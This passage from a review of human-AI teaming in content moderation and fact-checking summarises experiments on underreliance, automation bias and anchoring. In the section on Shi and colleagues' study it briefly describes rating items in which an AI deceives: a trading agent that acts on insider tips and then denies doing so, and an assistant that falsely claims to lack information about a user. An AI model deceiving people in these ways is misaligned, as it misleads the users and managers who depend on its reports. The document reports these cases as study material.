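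Park and colleagues then tested a form of escalation on 171 comments. Three copies of GPT-4o judged each comment with the notes in view, and non-Korean participants decided the 28 comments on which the copies disagreed. The combination was 78% accurate, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without notes. Most of the improvement came from the 143 comments that people never saw. The three copies got 112 of those right, and GPT-4o without notes would have got about 103, which accounts for about 9 of the 12 additional correct decisions. The researchers didn't have people judge all 171 comments alone, so it's unclear from this larger test whether the combination did better than both people alone and AI alone.

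### Better than people without the AI

Other experiments measure how much an AI helps people without giving a comparable score for the AI alone. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) ran one on toxic language. They registered their analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

The researchers recruited 232 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel for research studies. Each participant read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot, judged whether the final reply was toxic, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. An answer was correct if it matched the majority vote of a large group of human annotators.

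Participants always saw an existing annotation as well. It showed how one part of the annotator group, college-educated Asian women of the millennial generation, had labelled the reply, and it played the role of a first reviewer's opinion. The experiment tested what kinds of AI help would improve on this. Every participant judged seven conversations under each of four conditions, in varying order:

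| Help in addition to the existing annotation | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Signs of toxicity found by a method called HypotheSAEs | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Signs chosen by ComplLLM to complement the annotation | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |
| An AI's verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |

ComplLLM is a language model that Guo and colleagues trained to find evidence that the existing annotation doesn't reflect. If annotators reliably notice swearing but sometimes overlook encouragement of violence, pointing out the swearing adds little, but pointing out the encouragement may change the decision. Participants saw a short label such as "promotes violence", an excerpt from the conversation and a one-sentence explanation. HypotheSAEs also finds features that go with toxicity, but it doesn't account for what the annotators have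 already noticed.

Only ComplLLM's help clearly raised accuracy, by about 11 points, and the gain varied considerably from person to person. The plain verdict had no measurable benefit. This matters for moderation because an unexplained label or flag is a simple and familiar way to show an AI's assessment.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of these teams did worse than the AI or the human alone. Participants in the condition without AI help could still see the annotation, so they weren't entirely unaided, and the researchers didn't report how the AI scored on the conversations that participants read.

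In the wider dataset, the annotation agreed with the majority vote 84.7% of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, a participant who copied the annotation would have scored about 85%, far above even the best condition. Either participants made poor use of the annotation or they saw conversations on which it was less reliable.

When Guo and colleagues combined the annotation and ComplLLM's signs in a statistical model, accuracy on the dataset rose from 84.7% to 87.8%. Participants gained 11 points, compared with the statistical model's 3, because they started much lower. Much of their gain probably came from the signs helping them notice things the annotation already reflected, rather than adding what it lacked.

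*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which Google tested AI help with professional raters on a review queue covering more than 20 policies. In one part of the pilot, a language model highlighted the passages that mattered for the decision, and the raters then judged the content. Their precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. A 10-point rise in recall would mean, for example, catching 80 of every 100 violations instead of 70.

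Because both measures rose, the highlights probably helped raters tell violations from acceptable content, rather than just making them stricter. But the gain is relative to raters without highlights, so it doesn't show whether raters with highlights caught more violations than the model would have caught alone.

The Google study reports two other figures, but neither fairly compares the model with human raters. When the model worked as a filter, it had 95.1% recall and let Google decide 41.5% of the queue automatically. But a filter can reach high recall by passing every doubtful post to people, who then make the harder decisions. Thomas and colleagues also ran their models on 50,000 comments that Google's raters had already judged, and the best one agreed with the raters about 90% of the time or more, depending on the policy. This test used the raters' verdicts as the reference labels,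 so every disagreement counted as the model's error and the test couldn't have shown that the model was better.

### How thin the moderation evidence is

The following table puts these results side by side. Percentages are accuracy unless the cell names another measure.

| Task | Participants | AI alone | Human alone | Assisted | Comparison lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera et al.) | About 25 crowdworkers per group | 73% | 55% | 69% | Against the AI |
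| Offensive Korean comments (Park and colleagues) | 3 non-Koreans | 67%, or 92% with notes | 22% | 61% with notes | Against the AI |
| Toxic chatbot conversations (Guo and colleagues) | 232 online participants | No score on the same conversations | 49.8%, with an annotation in view | 48.0%, 48.2% or 60.9%, depending on the help | No clear loss against people without AI; unknown against the AI |
| Harmful content at Google (Thomas and colleagues) | Working raters | 95.1% recall as a filter, in a separate test | Used as the starting point | Precision and recall 9 to 11 points higher | None against people without AI; unsettled against the AI |

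Only the first two rows give accuracy for unaided people, the AI alone and people assisted by the AI on the same material. In both, assisted people were more accurate than unaided people but less accurate than the AI, so neither team did worse than both. One experiment used a mock-up AI and the other used 12 comments, so together they make a plausible case that a team can do worse than the AI alone in moderation, but they can't show how large or how common that loss is.

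Only one of the four experiments used working moderators, and it is the only one that reports recall. The other three report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a team that made more mistakes than the AI also missed more violations.

Larger studies of moderation address other questions. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) covers tweets in several languages and reports that AI alone would either remove large amounts of harmless material or miss a substantial share of the hate speech. Much of the difficulty came from crude or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the software ranked as most likely to be hateful, 38% were of this kind.

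That is a good reason to want people in the process, and the study estimates that human reviewers guided by AI could prevent most users' engagement with hate speech. But it simulated the reviewers by assuming how they make decisions, so it can't show whether the AI's score would change their judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) also uses content moderation as a case study, but it examines a way to divide the work between people and AI rather than AI advice to a moderator.

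All four experiments in the table concern text. Their results may not carry over to images and video, because a person can reread a short comment in seconds but can't check a long video so quickly. Evidence on images and video would have to come from related work such as deepfake detection. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one such study, in which Groh and colleagues compared human crowds, machines, and crowds helped by a machine.

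In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI working alone. They found no statistically significant difference in this comparison between experts and other participants, or between crowdworkers and everybody else, which gives little support for assuming that professional moderators avoid the problems crowdworkers have. But the experts included doctors, and a doctor who meets an unfamiliar AI in an experiment is in a different position from a moderator who has used the same software for months and has seen which of its flags other reviewers later overturned.

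## Whether the moderator or the AI is the better judge

When the AI is the better judge of a kind of post, a moderator who overrules it will usually be wrong, and may leave up a violation that the AI had caught. Rejecting a correct output is called underreliance, and it is the simplest way for a team to do worse than its AI.

Average skill is only a rough guide to whether the moderator or the AI will judge a particular post better. In the meta-analysis, teams tended to beat the AI when people were better than it overall. But a moderator who is worse overall can still be the better judge of one kind of post, such as the posts with slang in the earlier example. An experiment that reports only one accuracy figure for each side can't show which kinds of post the moderator judges better.

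### People and AI checking the same facts

The most detailed evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

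The AI was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for each, pick out useful quotations, reason about the claims and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which was a fairly good guide to how likely the AI was to be right.

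The researchers recruited participants from Prolific, an online research panel, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In the first round, 475 of them judged the sentences without help from the AI, though they could search the web. They were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. The scoring slightly favored the AI, because "can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer and the AI always gave a verdict.

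The AI was more accurate on average, but a majority vote of the participants was more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI's accuracy works out at about 92%, so overruling it at random there would usually have been a mistake.

When the researchers let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and people decide the rest, accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. The gain over the AI was only 1.6 points because people's 11-point lead applied to just 15% of the sentences. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

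### Nine kinds of help

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences on which it had low confidence. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. One of the nine saw a "debate", in which the AI produced arguments that the sentence was accurate and arguments that it wasn't.

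The table gives five of the groups' results on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What participants saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
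| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations without a verdict improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Every kind of help slowed people down.

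The researchers offered some participants a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and wrong verdicts still misled participants who could earn it.

Jain and colleagues count any mistake a person makes on a sentence the AI got right as underreliance. By this measure, people who saw a correct verdict and the reasoning behind it underrelied on 14% of those sentences. This definition is broad, since it also covers the 29% of the same sentences that the unaided group got wrong with no AI to rely on. Some of the 14% must come from people rejecting good advice, since they saw the correct verdict, but in the groups that never saw a verdict, the figure mostly reflects how hard the sentences were.

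The study's best result came from a further experiment, in which 264 people judged the sentences the AI was uncertain about, with the search results and quotations in view. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of these participants decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers attributed the improvement over the first round's 89.3% to the quotations. They acknowledge that practice could account for some of it, because the experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before.

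### How help for a novice can harm an expert

The final round suggests that practice is a good part of the explanation. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and with similar ones set by other teams. Four groups, averaging 471 people each, judged the full set of sentences.

Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%. Some of the improvement may be due to which raters came back rather than to learning. Dividing the sentences between the AI and unaided raters by confidence, as before, gave 90.3% accuracy. Adding the quotations did not meaningfully improve this (90.5%).

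Showing these raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%, about 4 points below that of unaided raters. They were still much more accurate than the AI on those sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, assisted raters did better than unaided ones but never matched the AI.

A little arithmetic shows why the effect of help depends on the person receiving it. On a yes-or-no question, whenever a rater and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the rater gives way to the AI in a share s of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Then

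change in the rater's accuracy = s × (AI's accuracy − rater's accuracy)

Suppose an AI judges 60 of 100 difficult posts correctly, while a new moderator working alone gets 52 right and an experienced one gets 78. If each moderator defers to the AI half the time, the new moderator's score rises to 56 and the experienced one's falls to 69. Both defer equally often, but the experienced moderator has more correct answers to lose and fewer mistakes for the AI to fix.

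Real raters are more selective than this about when to follow the AI. In the second round, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts made about half as many mistakes where the AI was right, but lost about a quarter of their correct answers where it was wrong. The net result was a small, statistically uncertain gain, even though the AI was worse than the raters at judging these sentences. As raters get better at judging the sentences, the same selectivity helps them less, so to keep benefiting they would also have to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

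A platform that tests a new AI tool on recent hires could easily see their accuracy rise and give the tool to everyone, including veterans who would have done better without it. If the platform upgrades to a model that is more accurate than the veterans, the tool may start to help them too.

### Who is better at moderation now

Published studies differ on whether moderators or AI are better at moderation itself. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that people were clearly better. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from content they don't want to appear beside. This work, called brand safety, differs from ordinary moderation because the content may break no rule. An alcohol brand, for example, has to avoid videos made for children.

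The researchers sampled 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were split evenly among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers and six AI models judged up to the first 60 seconds of each video.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
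| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found about as many of the unsuitable videos as the reviewers did, but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. There were 823 unsuitable videos, so Gemini must have caught about 805 and wrongly flagged about 150, while the reviewers caught about 800 and wrongly flagged about 15. Some of the models' mistakes came from taking words at face value. Two of them connected a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn-care company, with drugs, and all six made the same error with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. GPT-4o caught only 64% of the videos about death, injury and conflict, compared with 92% in each of the other categories.

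The reviewers' score of 0.98 may be too high. A senior colleague checked a sample of their decisions to produce it, so any mistake the senior colleague shared with a reviewer counted as correct for the reviewer and as an error for any model that disagreed. People who check someone else's decision may also be inclined to let it stand. In one case, though, a reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, and the senior colleague changed the decision to match what all the models had said.

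Nobody had trained the models for this task, and they were several generations old by late 2026. They were also far cheaper than the reviewers. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which matched the best model's score of 0.91, cost \$28 for the whole set, compared with \$974 for the reviewers. At that price, a platform could well prefer the AI even if it accepted the accuracy figures.

Meta, by contrast, claims that its AI does better than human reviewers. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* said that language models had beaten both its existing software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. In March 2026, Meta added that its AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays a broader claim that, in tests since March, the company's language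 models have made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more actual violations.

If those figures are right, the AI would make 87 mistakes for every 100 that reviewers make, and catch 77 violations for every 70 they catch. But as Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out, the figures come from Meta's internal tests, and the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Meta does say it compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before putting the model into use.

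Like Meta's earlier software, the language models learn from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder. A model can still judge posts better than the reviewers it learned from. Individual reviewers get tired and misread posts in different ways, and a model trained on thousands of their decisions can average out much of that error. It can't average out a mistake that most of the reviewers make, such as misreading a phrase from a dialect that few of them speak.

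The failures with nuance and non-English languages that Meta employees described to the Guardian could be of this sort. According to Infobae, the employees also said that each failure reaches more users because the AI works much faster than a person. They added that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. An insider whom The Decoder cites said the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit who can see them. Meta's Oversight Board is more hopeful about the new systems, but its co-chairs share some of these concerns. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

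Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 80 in English and 20 in other languages. An AI that made 57 mistakes in English and 30 in other languages would make 87 in total, which is 13% fewer, but it would make 50% more mistakes outside English. Employees who work on those other languages would see the system get worse. Only results for each language and type of violation could show whether this is happening at Meta.

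Counts of complaints can't show whether the moderator or the AI is the better judge. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae notes that the count doesn't prove that every decision was a mistake or that AI caused every suspension. The count may also have risen because more people heard of the group and reported their cases.

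Zefr and Meta each compared people's judgments with an AI's, but neither has published a test comparing moderators who could see the AI's output with the AI alone on the same posts. Their figures therefore don't show whether a team would do worse than the AI, even if one company is right about who is the better judge. If Meta's average holds, its reviewers are more likely to make a decision worse by overruling the AI than they would be with a weaker model. In Zefr's test, a reviewer who could pick out the harmless videos among Gemini's flags might well improve on the model, since roughly one flag in six was wrong.

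### Mistakes and different thresholds

The comparison of skill so far depends on each post having a correct answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C is accurate. But two careful people can agree on what a rude comment under a news story means and still disagree about whether to remove it.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared how three judges assessed the same comments on AOL, an American news portal. OpenWeb, the company that runs AOL's comment sections, used an AI that either published a comment immediately and sent it to a person to check, or held it until a person approved it. A professional moderator then made the final decision. OpenWeb later asked 863 of its registered users, who did not know about these decisions, whether each comment should stay up.

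There were only ten comments, two for each of five kinds of possible violation. The AI published seven of them and the professionals five, and users voted to publish in 66% of their decisions. Barnoy's figures for the individual comments give the following picture:

| Comments | AI | Professional | Users voting to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with private information, one personal attack, one violent | Publish | Publish | 91%, 83% and 82% |
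| One sexually explicit | Publish | Publish | 45% |
| One with private information, one sexually explicit, one hate speech | Publish | Block | 78%, 67% and 58% |
| One hate speech | Hold | Publish | 50.3% |
| One personal attack, one violent | Hold | Block | 56% and 50.5% |

The AI and the professionals disagreed on four of the ten comments. If the professionals' decisions are the reference labels, the AI was right on six comments and the professionals on all ten, so human review corrected four mistakes. If the labels come from the majority of users instead, the AI was right on six and the professionals on four. By that standard, human review made the system worse, because users sided with the AI on three of the four disputed comments.

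These two calculations use the same decisions but different labels. The labels determine whether the three comments that the AI published and the professionals blocked count as violations that a person caught or as cases of underreliance.

The users' reasons suggest that much of this disagreement was about how toxic a comment has to be before it is removed. In 38% of votes to publish, users said the comment wasn't toxic. In another 35%, they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal, and these votes made up almost a quarter of all users' decisions. In signal detection terms, these users recognised the toxicity but set a higher threshold for acting on it.

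Barnoy treats neither the professionals nor the users as a gold standard. Professionals apply a publisher's rules and consider its legal risks, while users say what they will tolerate. When the AI decided to publish a comment, it also sent it to a person, so the decision wasn't quite a verdict of "no violation". Ten comments are far too few to show how often the three groups disagree in general, and users saw them without the article or the surrounding conversation. OpenWeb ran the survey, although Barnoy analysed the data independently.

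Even so, the study shows how easily the choice of which labels count as correct can hide a team's loss of accuracy. Platforms often use their moderators' final decisions as the correct labels because those decisions are already on file. A team scored this way is right every time by definition, and every wrong override counts as a correction of the AI.

The opposite choice can create an apparent loss where there is none. Moderators who apply a strict rule will seem to reject good advice if the labels come from people who would remove less. The same happens if the AI learned from such labels and researchers use more of them to score the team, because the AI then has the same threshold for removal as the labels and the moderators don't.

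When a vote is close, a few people can decide the majority label. Of the 861 users who voted on the second violent comment, 435 wanted it published and 426 wanted it removed. If five of the 435 had switched, the label would have changed, and the AI and the professional, who both wanted to stop the comment, would have been scored right instead of wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how divided the judges were and scoring the closest cases separately. They can also ask the judges, before showing them any AI output, first whether the post breaks the written rule and then whether it should come down.

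## Why assisted moderators stop correcting the AI

A moderator can also lower the team's score by agreeing with the AI too readily. They may let a threatening post pass because the AI labeled it "no violation", even though they would have noticed the threat working alone. This lowered the team's score in the invented example of 1,000 violations, where the moderator mostly let unflagged posts pass.

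When a moderator goes along with the AI's mistake, the error is hard to see in a platform's records. The platform can review cases where a moderator overrules a correct flag, because the two decisions differ, but when both miss a violation, the record shows only that they agreed. Measuring how many of these errors a moderator would have caught alone requires a comparison with people who judged the same posts without the AI.

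### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists were studying this problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and they use two terms for it. Complacency means that people check an automated system less because they expect it to be right. Automation bias means that they tend to give its output more weight than the other evidence warrants.

In a 2010 paper cited by Shi and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. People doing several tasks at once take attention away from the one that a trusted system seems to be handling. They therefore check the system least when their workload is heavy and their trust in it is high.

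This can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a long post about a dispute between neighbours gives one neighbour's home address in its last line, which breaks the rules on private information. The AI doesn't flag the post, so the moderator skims the opening and moves on.

In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output. Suppose a user quotes a slur to condemn it, and the AI labels the post hate speech. The moderator sees the label, finds the slur and removes the post. They may not have read the sentence around the slur, or may have read it but given it too little weight against the label.

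### Four reasons a mistake gets through

Besides paying less attention, moderators may stop correcting the AI because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose the AI marks a ten-minute video "no violation", although the speaker threatens somebody in the eighth minute. An inattentive moderator stops watching after two minutes because, having seen the label, they expect to find nothing. An anchored moderator watches to the end but hears the threat as a joke because they started from "no violation".

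A third moderator notices the threat and has doubts, but agrees with the AI because that takes one click, while removing the video would mean finding the right rule and writing a reason. A fourth knows that the AI is usually right about threats, and more often than they are, so they decide to trust it.

The fourth moderator may be behaving reasonably. If they are less accurate than the AI and can't tell which of its outputs are wrong, always following it will raise their accuracy, even though they will never correct it. A platform that pays moderators to catch the AI's misses may still object to the fall in corrections, but the fall doesn't prove that anyone was careless or biased.

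Different experiments would be needed to tell the four explanations apart:

| Explanation | What to change or record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention to the post | How much of each post moderators open, with some obvious violations among the unflagged posts | They open less and miss even the obvious violations |
| Anchoring on the first answer | Whether moderators give their own answer before they see the AI's | Those who answer first correct the AI more, though they study the posts no longer |
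| Saving effort | How much work it takes to overrule the AI | Corrections rise when overruling gets easier |
| Reasonable deference | How often the AI is right, which moderators are told | They follow a weaker AI less and overrule it mainly where it is weak |

It is hard to tell from decision times alone why moderators stop correcting the AI. A moderator who decides faster with the AI might be paying less attention, avoiding work or sensibly trusting a good system.

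### Fewer corrections in eight datasets

The clearest sign that people with AI assistance miss corrections comes from a study by Shi and colleagues. Its raters judged material related to AI safety rather than posts on a platform. In one of the eight datasets, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, and in another, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. The others covered facts, cultural knowledge, reasoning and the choice between two chatbot replies.

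The 416 raters came from a pool that Prolific recruits for AI-related tasks. They gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, three per item in each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the group's decision.

In one condition, raters worked without help. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters wouldn't simply choose the one the model rated highest. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high. Raters could edit those and answered the rest themselves.

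| Items and kind of help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong, smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All items, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Unsafe household plans, candidate answers | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe household plans, smaller questions | 89.7% | 84.9% |

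Sonnet alone got about 1,370 items wrong. Unassisted raters were right on roughly 500 of those, but raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on only roughly 280, a drop of more than two in five. This reduced the share of all items on which raters could correct Sonnet from 12.7% to about 7%. Overall accuracy still fell by less than a percentage point, because assisted raters gave about 190 more correct answers than unassisted raters on the items Sonnet got right.

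With Gemini's smaller questions, raters' corrections fell from about 520 to about 320. But raters gained about 290 correct answers on the items Gemini got right, so their overall accuracy rose by 2 points, and the help would have looked like a success by that measure alone.

Refusing an unsafe plan is the closest thing in the study to catching a violation. Unassisted raters approved 10.3% of the unsafe plans. That share rose to 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with the smaller questions. Assisted raters were also more accurate on safe plans, so they may have become readier to approve plans of both kinds, which in signal detection terms would be a higher threshold for calling a plan unsafe.

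Only 11 people judged the household plans without assistance, compared with 21 and 43 in the two assisted conditions, so a few unusually careful raters could account for some of the difference. Averaged equally over the eight datasets, individual raters' accuracy on items the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and by 10.8 points with smaller questions (8.0 to 13.7). These intervals account for which items were chosen but not for which people were, so they make the result look more certain than it is.

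Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational comparisons. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show random assignment, so weaker raters in the assisted conditions could explain a lower score. But weaker raters would probably have done worse on all the items. With both kinds of help, accuracy fell on the items the model got wrong and rose on those it got right, as one would expect if the raters' answers had moved towards the model's.

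Also, "wrong" here means that the model answered incorrectly when working alone, and raters may have seen a different answer. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting raters. The figures therefore show that assisted raters' errors overlapped more with the model's, but not how often raters accepted wrong advice.

### What the raters seem to have been doing

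Three items from the study help show what happened. In the first, an automated trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but denied acting directly on them. The reference label was "not deceptive" because the message disclosed the tips' role, and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw the candidate answers called the message deceptive, as Sonnet did, but they were less confident than the unassisted raters. They seem to have had doubts but followed the model anyway.

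The second case looks more like haste. An AI assistant gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. Unassisted raters took between 22 and 50 seconds to recognise the deception. When raters were shown candidate answers, two of three missed it, and the two reliable timings were 9 and 28 seconds.

In the third, raters chose between two replies to a writer worried about how streaming had changed the art. Gemini broke the choice into smaller questions and answered them in favour of the second reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unassisted raters had chosen the first, which was also the reference answer. The assisted raters took 57 to 347 seconds, and the unassisted raters took 27 to 80. The longer times don't show that the assisted raters studied the replies more closely, because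 they could have spent the extra time on Gemini's questions.

These items can't show how common each process is, because the researchers chose them from the items on which assistance had the largest effects. The last example also depends on one person's preference between the replies, and that person had seen an earlier conversation that the raters hadn't.

Across the datasets, large increases in the time raters took didn't consistently come with gains in accuracy, so it's hard to blame inattention for everything. Making moderators spend longer on each post may not help much if they spend the extra time reading the AI's view.

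### When corrections didn't fall

An earlier experiment tested similar kinds of help and didn't find the same loss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. They offered help only on the questions where GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was least confident. People with this help saw the model's two most likely answers and a brief explanation of each.

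On the 46 test items that the model had answered correctly, this raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that chance could explain. The interval for that change runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7, which excludes a loss as large as the 16 points in the later study.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between items the AI got right and items it got wrong as overreliance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, which suggests they were only slightly suspicious of its mistakes. But the results don't show that the suggestions stopped people from making corrections they would otherwise have made.

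One reason may be that people working alone were right on only 19.3% of the items the model got wrong, compared with about 37% in the later study, so assistance had fewer correct answers to displace. The second suggestion was also sometimes correct when the model's main answer wasn't, which would have offset some of the harm. Unassisted participants could use the internet and other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of them may also have seen an AI's answer.

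Suggestions seemed to help more when people could easily check them. If the question was about a long text, people could use a suggested answer to work out what to look for. On tedious problems, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression, it gave them a reason to skip the work. A moderator might use a label in either way. They can check "threat at 8:10" by going to that moment in the video, but "no violation" doesn't identify any part to check.

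Xu and colleagues also suspected anchoring, because on some reasoning and science questions where people failed to take up a correct suggestion, it was often the second of the two shown. Order can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and saw similar failures. When the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer about deception chose the right one. Random guessing between "deceptive" and "not deceptive" would have been right half the time. The rationale for the top answer may have been more convincing.

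A second method in Xu and colleagues' experiment also lost people's corrections, but in a different way. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure about, and the model then wrote the final answer. A majority of unassisted people had been right on 9 of the 17 test items about deception, but this method got none right. The model's questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, and not about whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct its judgement on that. A moderation tool that divides a post into checks for nudity, slurs and threats could miss a published home address in the same way.

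### The effort of disagreeing

Neither study shows whether people agreed with the AI to save themselves work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing how much effort it took to disagree. Its 2,784 online participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers chose the figures themselves to control the errors, but labelled each one "according to the AI".

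The researchers had all participants mark the figures they rejected as incorrect, and randomly assigned some participants to enter the correct value as well. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the extra work made people more willing to agree.

The extra step didn't make people less accurate, however. Those who had to enter a value also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics found no clear difference in accuracy. The extra step mostly made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI. If the AI had called a post harmless, a moderator who responded in the same way would miss more violations but also remove fewer harmless posts.

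The direction of this effect depends on which decision takes more work. If removing a post requires choosing a rule and writing a reason, while leaving it up takes one click, a moderator who wants to save effort will be reluctant to remove posts, even ones the AI has correctly flagged. If the rule and reason are filled in automatically whenever the moderator accepts a flag, the easiest choice is to agree with the AI whether or not it flags the post.

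Beck and colleagues also gave half the participants three correct figures from the AI at the start and the other half three wrong ones, but this didn't change how they handled the remaining seven. Anyone who adjusted their trust to the AI's record should have become more suspicious after three mistakes in a row, provided they noticed them. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help either, but it was only 75 pence, and people may have doubted they could win it.

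Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. This is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics could have made them better at the task.

Suspicion helps when an AI is often wrong, and here four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A platform shouldn't conclude from this that it needs to hire sceptics. Suppose a sceptic spots 10 percentage points more of the wrong outputs than a colleague does, but also wrongly rejects 5 points more of the correct ones. If four in seven outputs are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is about 3.6 points higher than the colleague's. If only one in ten is wrong, it is 3.5 points lower.

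Some mistakes also got through because people didn't understand the rules, and without that understanding even a careful reader can't correct the AI. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of those that required understanding the definitions, which were on the screen. Every participant saw the supposed AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have spotted without those figures.

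### Better AI and less checking

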